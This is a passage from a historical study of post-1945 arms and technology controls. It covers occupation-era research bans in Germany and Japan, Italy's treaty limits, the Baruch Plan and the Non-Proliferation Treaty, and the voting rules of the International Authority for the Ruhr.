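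Only authorised establishments could do research. The Allied Control Council required them to report every four months on each project, its possible uses, cost and funding, in enough detail for a competent person to check the results. They also had to write an annual report in plain language and register all their scientific and technical staff. Active Nazis in senior posts had to be removed, but past weapons work was not in itself grounds for dismissal. The Council set penalties ranging from prison to hard labour and, in serious cases, death.

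German scientists did a good deal of this paperwork. According to the CIA's *Research Establishments*, the agency's library held a complete set of the applications, notifications and reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. These records are evidence that the licensing system operated, but not that it caught much, since a scientist hiding a project was unlikely to report it. The four commanders decided on permissions separately, so a project could be legal in one zone and illegal in another. The law applied only in Germany, and the Americans and the Soviets both took German rocket engineers to their own countries to continue the work that it banned.

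### Japan under the Supreme Commander

Japan, unlike Germany, still had a government when it surrendered. In August 1945 its leaders accepted the Allied terms on the understanding that the emperor would keep his prerogatives. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, replied that the emperor and the government would be subject to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, who would take whatever steps he thought proper. Takako Ueta's account, in the volume edited by Tanner, shows how useful the surviving government was to the Allies. The Japanese general staff planned the demobilisation itself, and about 7.2 million men laid down their arms within weeks.

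The Supreme Commander was General Douglas MacArthur, who also commanded the American forces in the region. In principle, the thirteen-state Far Eastern Commission in Washington set his policy. An Allied Council for Japan, with American, British, Soviet and Chinese members, advised him in Tokyo. Ueta finds that in practice the Commission tended to confirm what the Americans had already decided. It did not meet until late February 1946, six months after the surrender, and each of the four main powers had a veto. MacArthur therefore had more freedom to act than any of the four commanders in Germany, each of whom had to take the other three into account.

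His orders covered research as well as weapons. On 22 September 1945 his headquarters banned the production of arms, warships and aircraft, including civilian aircraft, and demanded a report on every laboratory in Japan. The same directive prohibited research on large-scale separation of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. On 23 November the occupation forces destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, particle accelerators used for research in nuclear physics. After American scientists protested, the US War Department admitted that the order to destroy them had been a mistake.

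In December 1946 American officials proposed in a paper that Japan should mine and refine radioactive materials only with the Supreme Commander's specific approval. The paper, published by the US State Department, went to the Far Eastern Commission, which then banned research on atomic energy outright. Ueta dates the ban to January 1950 but cites a collection printed in 1949, so January 1947 is more likely.

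### Article 9

Japan's post-war constitution came into force on 3 May 1947. In Article 9, the Japanese people renounce war and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes, and pledge never to maintain armed forces or "other war potential". People in Japan have argued ever since about whether the Americans imposed this article.

In February 1946 MacArthur rejected the Japanese government's draft constitution and had his own staff write another in about a week. His staff gave it to Japanese ministers before the Far Eastern Commission had held its first meeting. The ministers understood that accepting it would help protect the emperor from prosecution, and they could hardly have refused. In Krasner's terms, the drafting was at least coercion and perhaps imposition.

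The case against calling Japan's constitution imposed begins with MacArthur's later claim that the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, had suggested renouncing war. Historians disagree about whether to believe MacArthur, who had an obvious motive for saying so. Ueta attributes the constitution mainly to MacArthur's idea and his staff's draft, but also writes that the Japanese people supported it. The Diet, Japan's parliament, changed the text, inserting a phrase before the ban on armed forces that ties the ban to the aim of the preceding paragraph. Later governments relied on such wording to argue that Japan could keep forces for its own defence.

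Events after the drafting are better evidence than anything about Shidehara. On 8 July 1950, two weeks after the Korean War began, MacArthur ordered Japan to create a National Police Reserve, which grew into today's Self-Defence Forces. The following January John Foster Dulles, who was negotiating the peace treaty for the United States, asked the prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, what Japan would contribute to the defence of the free world. Yoshida answered that rearmament would ruin the economy. A Japanese memorandum the next day added that neighbouring countries still feared Japanese aggression. The United States, which had disarmed Japan, was now pressing it to rearm, and the Japanese government was resisting.

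After the occupation ended in 1952, only the Japanese could change the constitution, and Ueta wrote forty years later that they still had not. Japanese governments also added their own limits. In 1967 the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, announced that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, and until 1987 governments capped defence spending at one per cent of national product. It seems fair to say that the Americans imposed Article 9 and that the Japanese then chose to keep it. That choice was easier because American forces protected the country under a security pact.

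### A peace treaty without inspectors

The first American plans for peace with Japan were harsh. In June 1946 the State Department sent Britain, the Soviet Union and China a draft treaty under which the four powers would keep Japan disarmed. Japan would not have been a party to it. The Japanese foreign ministry complained that this would give the four powers unlimited discretion, and suggested that Japan join the treaty to protect its interests.

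By October 1948 the United States wanted a peace treaty with Japan that was as brief, general and "nonpunitive" as possible. Britain moved in the same direction, and in December 1949 its military planners accepted a Japanese army and rejected any control agency. Australia and New Zealand held out longest. In February 1951 Australia still wanted to limit the size and types of Japanese armaments, supervise imports of munitions and destroy shipyards that Japan did not need in peacetime. The Americans persuaded both countries to give way by offering them a defence pact, the ANZUS treaty, which the three signed on 1 September 1951.

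On 8 September 1951, 49 countries, including Japan, signed the peace treaty in San Francisco. It set no limits on Japanese armaments and provided for no inspection. The Soviet Union refused to sign. The same day, Japan and the United States signed the security pact that let American troops stay.

Japan had a real say in the text of the treaty but not much choice about the American bases. Ueta describes the peace as consulted rather than dictated, since the Americans showed Japan every draft and the foreign ministry asked for amendments. But a Japanese government paper of January 1951, which Ueta also cites, shows that Japan was ready to accept any American military demand in return for a treaty.

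### Italy's military clauses

Italy had changed sides in 1943 and fought beside the Allies, yet its peace treaty was much stricter than Japan's. Leopoldo Nuti and Ilaria Poggiolini describe its terms in another chapter of the volume edited by Tanner. The treaty of February 1947 limited Italy to 185,000 soldiers, 65,000 Carabinieri (military police) and 200 medium and heavy tanks. It allowed 200 fighters and reconnaissance aircraft but no bombers. Italy had to scrap its submarines, give up most of its fleet to the victors, and demilitarise strips of land along its borders with France and Yugoslavia. Allied ambassadors in Rome supervised compliance, and their military staff could inspect sites.

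The limits on the army and air force were close to what Italy had asked for, and its forces in 1946 were well below them. The Italian generals objected more to losing their border defences, without which they thought they could not defend the country.

Italy avoided calling openly for revision and bargained with each power separately. The United States and Britain gave up their shares of the Italian fleet on condition that Italy scrapped the ships, then let it keep most of the smaller ones. France gave up 24 ships from its share of 43 and let Italy keep 348 of the 977 fortifications on their border. The Soviet Union insisted on receiving its share of the ships.

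In June 1948 the American embassy in Rome reviewed Italy's compliance and found breaches of 20 of the 27 military articles. Italy had 463 tanks, some of which did not work, and more than 100,000 police and finance guards trained along military lines. The embassy distinguished breaches that helped Italy defend itself from those that came from carelessness or national pride. It concluded that strict enforcement would be against Western interests, and the inspecting governments preferred to leave the breaches alone.

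The Korean War finished the process. American officials wanted Italy to rearm within NATO, and the treaty limits hindered this. Italian ministers also complained that Japan had received a milder peace. At the end of 1951 the United States, Britain and France declared that they no longer considered the military clauses binding. In 1952, after the Soviet Union had vetoed Italy's admission to the United Nations for the fifth time, Italy declared its obligations to Moscow void as well.

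### Handing control back in West Germany

West Germany got its powers back more slowly, and at first by proclamation. On 8 April 1949 the American, British and French foreign ministers agreed on an Occupation Statute for the new state they planned to create from their zones. Three Allied generals proclaimed it without a German vote. The statute, printed in the Federal Register (1949), gave the Germans full powers of government except in reserved fields, which included disarmament and related scientific research, foreign affairs, foreign trade and the Ruhr.

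The most important change was that Germans no longer needed prior permission for ordinary laws, as they had under military government. These laws now took effect 21 days after the Allies received them, unless the Allies objected. Changes to the constitution still needed the Allies' express approval, and the Allies could take back full authority if they thought it essential to security or to German democracy. They promised to review the statute within 18 months.

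An Allied High Commission of three civilian commissioners replaced the military governors. In an unpublished memorandum, the ministers agreed that the Allies' direct powers should be "temporary and self-liquidating", except in matters of security. In his covering note to the papers, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Truman* (US State Department, 1949), Dean Acheson doubted that the ministers would have agreed at that point without the North Atlantic Treaty, which twelve Western countries had signed four days earlier. The treaty gave France the American guarantee against attack that it had lacked in the 1920s.

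The Military Security Board remained responsible for security. The three powers had set up this inspection body a few months earlier to keep the western zones disarmed and to monitor their industry and research. Its work resembled that of the IMCC, except that Allied troops occupied the territory where it worked.

The Petersberg Agreement of 22 November 1949 was the first of these steps to carry a German signature. Shack summarised it that month in *Public Power*, a column in Harvard's student newspaper. The Allies slowed the removal of factories as reparations and spared the huge Thyssen steelworks in the Ruhr. They had been removing plants that might contribute to a war, and would now remove only those useful for nothing else. West Germany could send consuls abroad, build slow merchant ships of limited size and join the Council of Europe. In return the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, agreed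 to join the International Authority for the Ruhr, which shared out the region's coal and steel. Shack wrote that the Allies had also invited Germans to take part in the Military Security Board, but the West German government in fact promised only to cooperate with it and gained no vote.

The opposition leader, Kurt Schumacher, called Adenauer "Chancellor of the Allies", and parliament suspended Schumacher for it. Adenauer could have refused to sign the Petersberg Agreement, a choice no German had in 1945, but the dismantling of German factories would then have continued. West Germany did not regain most of its sovereignty until 1955.

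### How much the Cold War explains

Shack described the Petersberg concessions as at best a vote of confidence in German democracy and at worst a bid for another ally against the Soviet Union. The documents support the second motive in Germany, Italy and Japan. The embassy in Rome gave it as a reason for tolerating breaches, and American planners cited Soviet expansion when they decided to go easier on Japan. Ueta attributes the mild peace with Japan to the lessons of history as well as the Cold War.

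Those lessons were mostly about Versailles. The State Department wanted to give a former enemy as much freedom as possible, and MacArthur was already pressing for an early peace in 1947. By then Japan had no forces left to disarm. In 1949 the Allies also said they wanted fewer staff and lower costs in Germany, and a Germany held to half its pre-war industry would have needed American aid for years. Some relaxation of control was therefore likely even without a Soviet threat. France, which still feared Germany more than it feared Russia, would probably have slowed it.

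The experience of other countries suggests that each bloc let its own side rearm, but that military limits could last for decades where lifting them needed the consent of both blocs. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, the Soviet Union's new allies, blatantly violated the military limits in their 1947 peace treaties. Mihály Fülöp, in his chapter in the volume edited by Tanner, attributes these violations to Moscow's preparations for war against Yugoslavia. Finland's limits lasted until 1990, as did the ban on guided missiles in Austria's 1955 treaty with all four occupying powers, although Heinz Vetschera blames much of the trouble the ban caused on Austria's own over-strict reading of the text.

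The design of the controls also affected how the victors could return authority. In Germany each commander held full authority in his own zone, so the three Western powers could hand back theirs without Soviet consent. In Japan the United States held nearly all of the authority and could give it up by treaty even though the Soviet Union refused to sign. The limits on Italy came from a treaty that gave the Soviet Union rights too, so the Western powers could release Italy only from its obligations to themselves.

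## The victors' plan to control atomic energy in 1946 and the treaty that followed

When the occupying powers banned applied nuclear physics in Germany in April 1946, they had already begun to discuss limits on their own atomic work. The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers had proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in December 1945, and the General Assembly created it the next month. Only the United States had the bomb. In November 1945 it had joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no country could keep a monopoly of such weapons and that they wanted international control. Conditions were about as favourable as they could be for victors to put a decisive technology under a common authority, because they had just won a war together and the leading state expected to lose its lead anyway.

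### An authority that would do the dangerous work itself

In January 1946 James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the problem, and the committee passed most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, and the other three were company executives. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what people soon called the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

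The consultants had expected to design an inspection system, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. The plants that make fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need an inspection staff of 300, whereas about 400 Allied officers had inspected the whole German army and its arms factories in the 1920s. The inspectors would have to check workers in person, whatever their rank, and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anybody else.

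The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the "dangerous" activities itself: mining and refining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. This would make violations easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owners meant to do with the ore. The Authority would need to do its own research so that it would know of new routes to a bomb before any government did.

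States and companies could do everything else under licence, including most research, the production of radioactive isotopes for medicine, and some power generation. Their power reactors would run on "denatured" fuel from the Authority, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb without a large and conspicuous effort. Even so, they estimated that about half of all atomic power would have to come from the Authority's own plants. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI, points out that denaturing cannot make fuel safe in this way, so the real share might have been higher.

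Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs and time to respond. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country, and they wanted at most a token guard.

The plan left to negotiation which decisions the Authority could take alone, which needed the approval of the Security Council or individual governments, and when the United States would give up its bombs. The Authority would first survey and take control of uranium and thorium, and the American plants and bombs would follow on an agreed schedule. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs immediately. The consultants also reassured American readers that if the arrangement collapsed halfway, the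 plants on American soil would leave the country in a favourable position.

### Baruch's changes

In March 1946 President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority, the distinction between dangerous and safe activities, and the spreading of plants around the world, but he hardened the plan in two ways.

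The consultants had relied mainly on early warning. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach to enforcement as based on transparency and cooperation. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block sanctions in the Security Council, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic treaty. He said a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates.

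According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately criticised this clause as "unrealistic". Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought it would achieve nothing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, explained why in an attack on the plan that became public in September 1946. If a great power broke the treaty, the other members could do whatever they thought necessary, including war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. The clause therefore gave the Americans little extra security but would have required the Soviet Union to agree in advance that a hostile majority could punish it.

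Baruch also changed the timing. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its full know-how only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, and the Americans could then withdraw having given up little. The criticism applies almost as much to the consultants' plan, which also put the survey of raw materials first. But the consultants had left the date for ending bomb production open, and Baruch made it depend on the success of everything else.

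Zaidi and Dafoe also write that Baruch moved responsibility for mining and refining from the Authority to private industry, but his speech was vaguer. He wanted the Authority to bring uranium under its "dominion", with the form of control depending on each deposit's geology and economics. He spoke of "managerial control or ownership", where the consultants had mostly spoken of ownership.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

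On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a three-page draft treaty, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It would have banned making or using atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would apply.

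Gromyko defended the Soviet plan on grounds of sovereignty. In July he repeated that nations should punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet’s Proposal*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. By the end of the month he was complaining that people had misread him, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions too (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*). He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Because the Soviet Union had a veto, the Council could never have imposed sanctions on it.

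Both plans had the same weakness, since each required the other side to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan would have made the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone had checked what the Soviets were building, and Baruch's would have made the Soviets open their territory while the Americans still had bombs.

The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises cables from Stalin's files in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed on 7 November to offer permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could in appropriate cases decide by majority vote.

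The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American plan on 30 December 1946 at Lake Success, New York. The United States, Britain, France, China and six smaller countries voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, written for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the result a triumph for the plan and thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. But the two sides also still disagreed about the order of steps. In the same debate, Gromyko again demanded an immediate treaty banning atomic weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a single control treaty.

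Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council, though they are right that the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The Commission could only make recommendations, which the Soviet Union could block in the Council. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. In 1948 the United States and most of the Commission's members proposed suspending its work. The Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, accused them in the Security Council of trying to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons.

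### The McMahon Act

While the Commission was still negotiating, Congress made American atomic knowledge much harder to share. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The debate in Washington was mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should run the atomic programme, and the Act put civilians in charge.

The Act created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

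Congress made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had also agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 and again in 1958, when the two countries resumed close cooperation on weapons.

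The McMahon Act did not rule out an international authority, because any later treaty that conflicted with the Act would override it. But the Senate would have had to approve such a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and senators who would not share reactor designs with Britain seem unlikely to have agreed to hand whole plants to a body with Soviet members.

### Why the plan failed

Stalin may have ruled out an agreement before Baruch spoke. He ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to agree to any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The cables from 1946 fit this view. According to the Wilson Center account, Stalin's care over the Soviet position does not mean he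 wanted an agreement, since he also had an interest in denying the Americans any political gain from their monopoly.

Soviet distrust of the proposed Authority was also reasonable. Skobeltsyn expected that any international controlling body would really be American. The voting gave him grounds for this, because the Soviet Union could count on only one ally on the twelve-member commission.

Other historians put more of the blame on Baruch and the American government. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda. The House Foreign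 Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, introduced the plan more favorably, as an "early, serious attempt" at control.

Baruch certainly made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. The gentler Acheson–Lilienthal version also seems unlikely to have succeeded, although nobody presented it to Stalin in its original form, because it too would have sent foreign geologists across the Soviet Union before the Americans had given up any bombs.

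A third group of explanations starts from the two countries' conflicting interests. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because inspection good enough to reassure one side exposes the other to attack. In 1946 American planners knew very little about where the Soviet atomic plants were. Inspectors would have located them, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust American generals not to use the information. The Americans had demobilised most of their army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so early disarmament looked equally dangerous to them.

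Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and suggest that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides or far less rivalry over Europe. This seems the best reading, but as they note, historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. It is also hard to test what Stalin would have refused, because nobody made him a better offer.

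Some people in the West wanted to impose the plan. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept Baruch's terms or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no government tried it. The American public was tired of war, and officials thought the Soviet bomb was still years away. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and few good targets for them, and a strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Americans could destroy Japan's cyclotrons in 1945 because their troops occupied the country, but they did not occupy the Soviet Union, a former ally with a much larger army in Europe than their own.

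### The Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest body to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The authority proposed in 1946 would have owned mines and run plants, whereas the IAEA mostly checked that countries did not divert the materials or equipment they had received for civilian use. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, fairly calls the IAEA "much weaker", but governments could join it without giving up anything they already had.

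France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union now shared an interest in stopping the spread, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts of a treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

The treaty divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and Article III obliges them to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful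 nuclear energy and promises access to equipment and know-how. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

The bargain resembles the one in the Treaty of Versailles, where Germany's disarmament was supposed to lead to everyone else's. But the non-nuclear states influenced the drafting of the later treaty. They pressed for Article VI, and Italy and others opposed a treaty without a time limit, so the text called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue. In December 1967 the United States and Britain also offered to open their civilian plants to inspection, because industrial countries had complained that the rules would put their companies at a disadvantage.

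### Why states joined an unequal treaty

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up very little, because few states in 1968 could have built a bomb. Those that could not gained some assurance about their neighbours in exchange for promising not to build one. Finland, whose 1947 peace treaty already banned it from having atomic weapons, signed on the first day and in 1971 became the first state to conclude one of the new inspection agreements. Ireland had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958, and Latin American governments had agreed in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons.

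Sweden is the better test because it had the means to build nuclear weapons and had considered doing so. It did research on them for about two decades, but by the 1960s many of its officers and politicians had concluded that a small arsenal would take money from its ordinary forces and make the country a target. It ratified the treaty in January 1970. Sweden had no allies to force this choice, although it probably expected American help in a war.

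Alliance pressure is clearest in countries that relied on American troops. Many West German politicians hated the treaty, and Franz Josef Strauss, then finance minister, compared it to Versailles. The United States pressed West Germany to sign, and the Soviet Union wanted West Germany's signature more than any other country's. Willy Brandt's government signed in November 1969, a month after taking office, and West Germany ratified in 1975. Brandt also wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, so it's hard to say how much the pressure influenced his decision.

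South Korea is a plainer case of outside pressure. It signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it, and in the early 1970s it secretly began work towards a bomb. Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor, and South Korea ratified in April 1975. The United States then threatened to withhold finance for another reactor, and hinted that the alliance could suffer, unless South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

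India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. India objected that it discriminated between states, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by coordinating their rules, and over the next two decades most of them stopped selling reactors to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. This was go-it-alone power in Gruber's sense, because staying out now had greater disadvantages than in 1968. India still did not join, and in 2008 the exporters exempted it from the rule.

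The treaty's long membership list is therefore weaker evidence of free consent than it looks, because the states with the strongest reasons to want a bomb either stayed out or came under pressure.

| Question | Non-nuclear members | The five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Could the state refuse? | Yes, though refusal could be costly for an ally or a buyer of reactors | Yes, and France and China stayed out until 1992 |
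| Whom do the rules bind? | They may not have nuclear weapons and must accept inspection | They may keep their weapons, may not pass them on, and must negotiate on disarmament |
| Who votes? | Each had a vote on extending the treaty in 1995 | Each had the same vote, and any of them can block an amendment |
| Who can end them? | Each can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Each has the same right |

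The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council, where the permanent members kept the veto that Baruch wanted to remove in atomic matters. For more than two decades the agency mostly checked the material governments declared, and its members strengthened inspections only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. Until then, non-nuclear states could threaten to let it lapse if the five made no progress on disarmament. They gave up that threat in return for principles on disarmament and stronger review conferences, but neither set a deadline for any of the five to give up its weapons.

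## The International Authority for the Ruhr, 1949–1952

In 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created the International Authority for the Ruhr to divide the region's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. They offered West Germany membership with three of the fifteen votes, but the terms were unequal because the Authority had no power over industry outside Germany.

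### Why the Ruhr mattered and what France wanted

The Ruhr was the most industrialised region in Europe, and the countries around it depended on its coal. France and Belgium had occupied it in 1923 to collect reparations. During the Second World War the American treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, wanted to remove its factories, close its mines and place it under a United Nations agency. Carl Ophüls, a West German justice ministry official, recalled in the government's bulletin that the Allies never seriously tried to do this (*Von der Ruhrbehörde zum Schumanplan*, 1951). He pointed out that even the early limits on German steel assumed that the Ruhr would go on working.

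According to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, an overview from a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, the French foreign ministry demanded international ownership of the Ruhr's mines and steelworks, not just limits on industry. In February 1947 France proposed an international organisation that would manage the Ruhr's industries and distribute their output. It wanted to prevent the Ruhr from ever supplying another war and the big German trusts from forming again. The Americans and the British suspected that France also hoped to replace Germany as the continent's leading industrial power, which they would not accept.

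Britain had considered international ownership too, with Soviet participation, but gave up both ideas after its distrust of Soviet policy grew in 1946. In November 1947 the British and the Americans put a German administration in charge of the mines. A year later they issued a law on reorganising the Ruhr's coal and steel companies, despite France's objection that a future German government should have no right to decide who owned them.

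In March 1948 the United States agreed to an authority that would regulate the Ruhr, on condition that this body supported the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. The six governments settled the principles in London by 1 June, in the same talks that planned a West German state. The British accepted the Authority largely because they needed French consent to that state. France gained a share in deciding where Ruhr coal went, but gave up its demand for international ownership of the mines.

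The six signed the agreement on 28 April 1949, and it took effect at once because it needed only their signatures. Ophüls dates the signing to 28 December 1948 and treats April as the date of ratification, probably because the six had published a draft in December.

### What the Authority could do

Article 14 of the treaty, reprinted in CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), gave the Authority its main power, which was to set the minimum amounts of coal, coke and steel that the Ruhr had to make available for export. Germany could use the rest. The Authority had to give other countries adequate access while considering Germany's essential needs. It also had to respect the programmes of the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), which coordinated the Marshall Plan, and any ceiling the occupiers had set on German steel production. It did not decide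 how much each importing country received.

Germany could have formally met an export minimum but defeated its purpose, for example by making the coal too expensive to transport. Article 15 therefore let the Authority examine German prices, rail charges, tariffs, quotas and trade practices that affected Ruhr products. If the Authority found that one of these measures was artificial or discriminatory and harmed foreign access or trade, it could require the Germans to change or end it. In doing so, it had to consider both international security and Germany's need to protect its commercial position.

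Article 20 let the Authority demand regular reports and forecasts of production, distribution and consumption. In the Ruhr it could also question officials and companies, hear witnesses and examine records and plants. Its investigators would mostly have read accounts and freight rates, unlike the Allied inspectors of the 1920s, who had searched barracks for hidden rifles.

Article 22 required the occupation authorities to enforce all this during the Control Period, the agreement's term for the time in which the occupying powers held supreme authority. The authorities could modify an export decision that conflicted with their own agreements on aid or coal allocation, but had to carry out rulings on prices and transport as they stood. The Control Period continued after West Germany got a government in September 1949, because the American, British and French foreign ministers had agreed in the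 *Agreed Memorandum Regarding the Principles Governing the Exercise of Powers and Responsibilities* (1949) to keep supreme authority.

After the Control Period, or earlier if the occupiers agreed, the German government would have to carry out the Authority's decisions itself. If it failed to do so, Article 24 required the representatives of the six signatories to send it a written notice and hear its reasons. If the reasons did not satisfy them, they could declare Germany in default and recommend measures against it. They could also order Germany to suspend an action immediately while the Authority investigated, and Germany would then have fifteen days to ask for a hearing. Any recommendations made during the Control Period would go to the occupation authorities, who had troops in the country.

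The Authority could also have become stronger over time. Articles 17 to 19 allowed it to take over some of the occupiers' powers when the occupiers gave them up, including enforcing disarmament, preventing excessive concentration of ownership, keeping Nazi supporters out of management and supervising investment plans. Through these articles, France might eventually have gained some of the influence over management that it had failed to get in 1948.

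Article 32 kept the agreement in force until a peace settlement with Germany decided its future. Article 33 let the three occupying powers end it sooner after consulting the other signatories. Once their special position in Germany ended, early termination would require the agreement of all six signatories. Germany had no vote on termination in either case.

### Fifteen votes

The United States, Britain, France and Germany had three votes each on the Authority's Council, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight votes, so the three occupying powers, with nine between them, could together make these decisions without the other four members.

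At first the occupiers also cast Germany's votes. Article 9 gave these votes to a joint representative, in practice a British officer, until the occupying powers decided that a German government had taken on Germany's obligations. Until then the occupiers controlled twelve of the fifteen votes, exactly the number needed for the few decisions with a higher threshold, such as rules of procedure and export quotas for pig iron.

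Once Germany cast its own votes, they mattered only when the occupying powers disagreed.

| Members voting together | Votes | Enough to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | 9 | Yes |
| United States and Britain | 6 | No |
| France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | 6 | No |
| United States, Britain and Germany | 9 | Yes |
| France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Germany | 9 | Yes |
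| Everyone except Britain and Germany | 9 | Yes |

The German votes could sometimes be decisive, so Ophüls exaggerated a little when he complained that they nowhere were. If the Americans and the British opposed France and its three smaller neighbours, each side had six votes and Germany could choose the winner. But Germany and one large ally could not block a decision that all the others supported.

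Germany had no vote on the most serious questions. Only the six signatories voted on default, and a majority of their twelve votes was enough. The three occupying powers could therefore declare Germany in default by themselves, and two of them could do so with Luxembourg's vote. Only the signatories could amend the agreement, exercise any disarmament powers that passed to the Authority, or hold the chair, which rotated among them. Germany paid a fifth of the Authority's expenses, in proportion to its votes, whereas it had paid for all of the Allied inspection after 1919.

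### Rules for one coalfield

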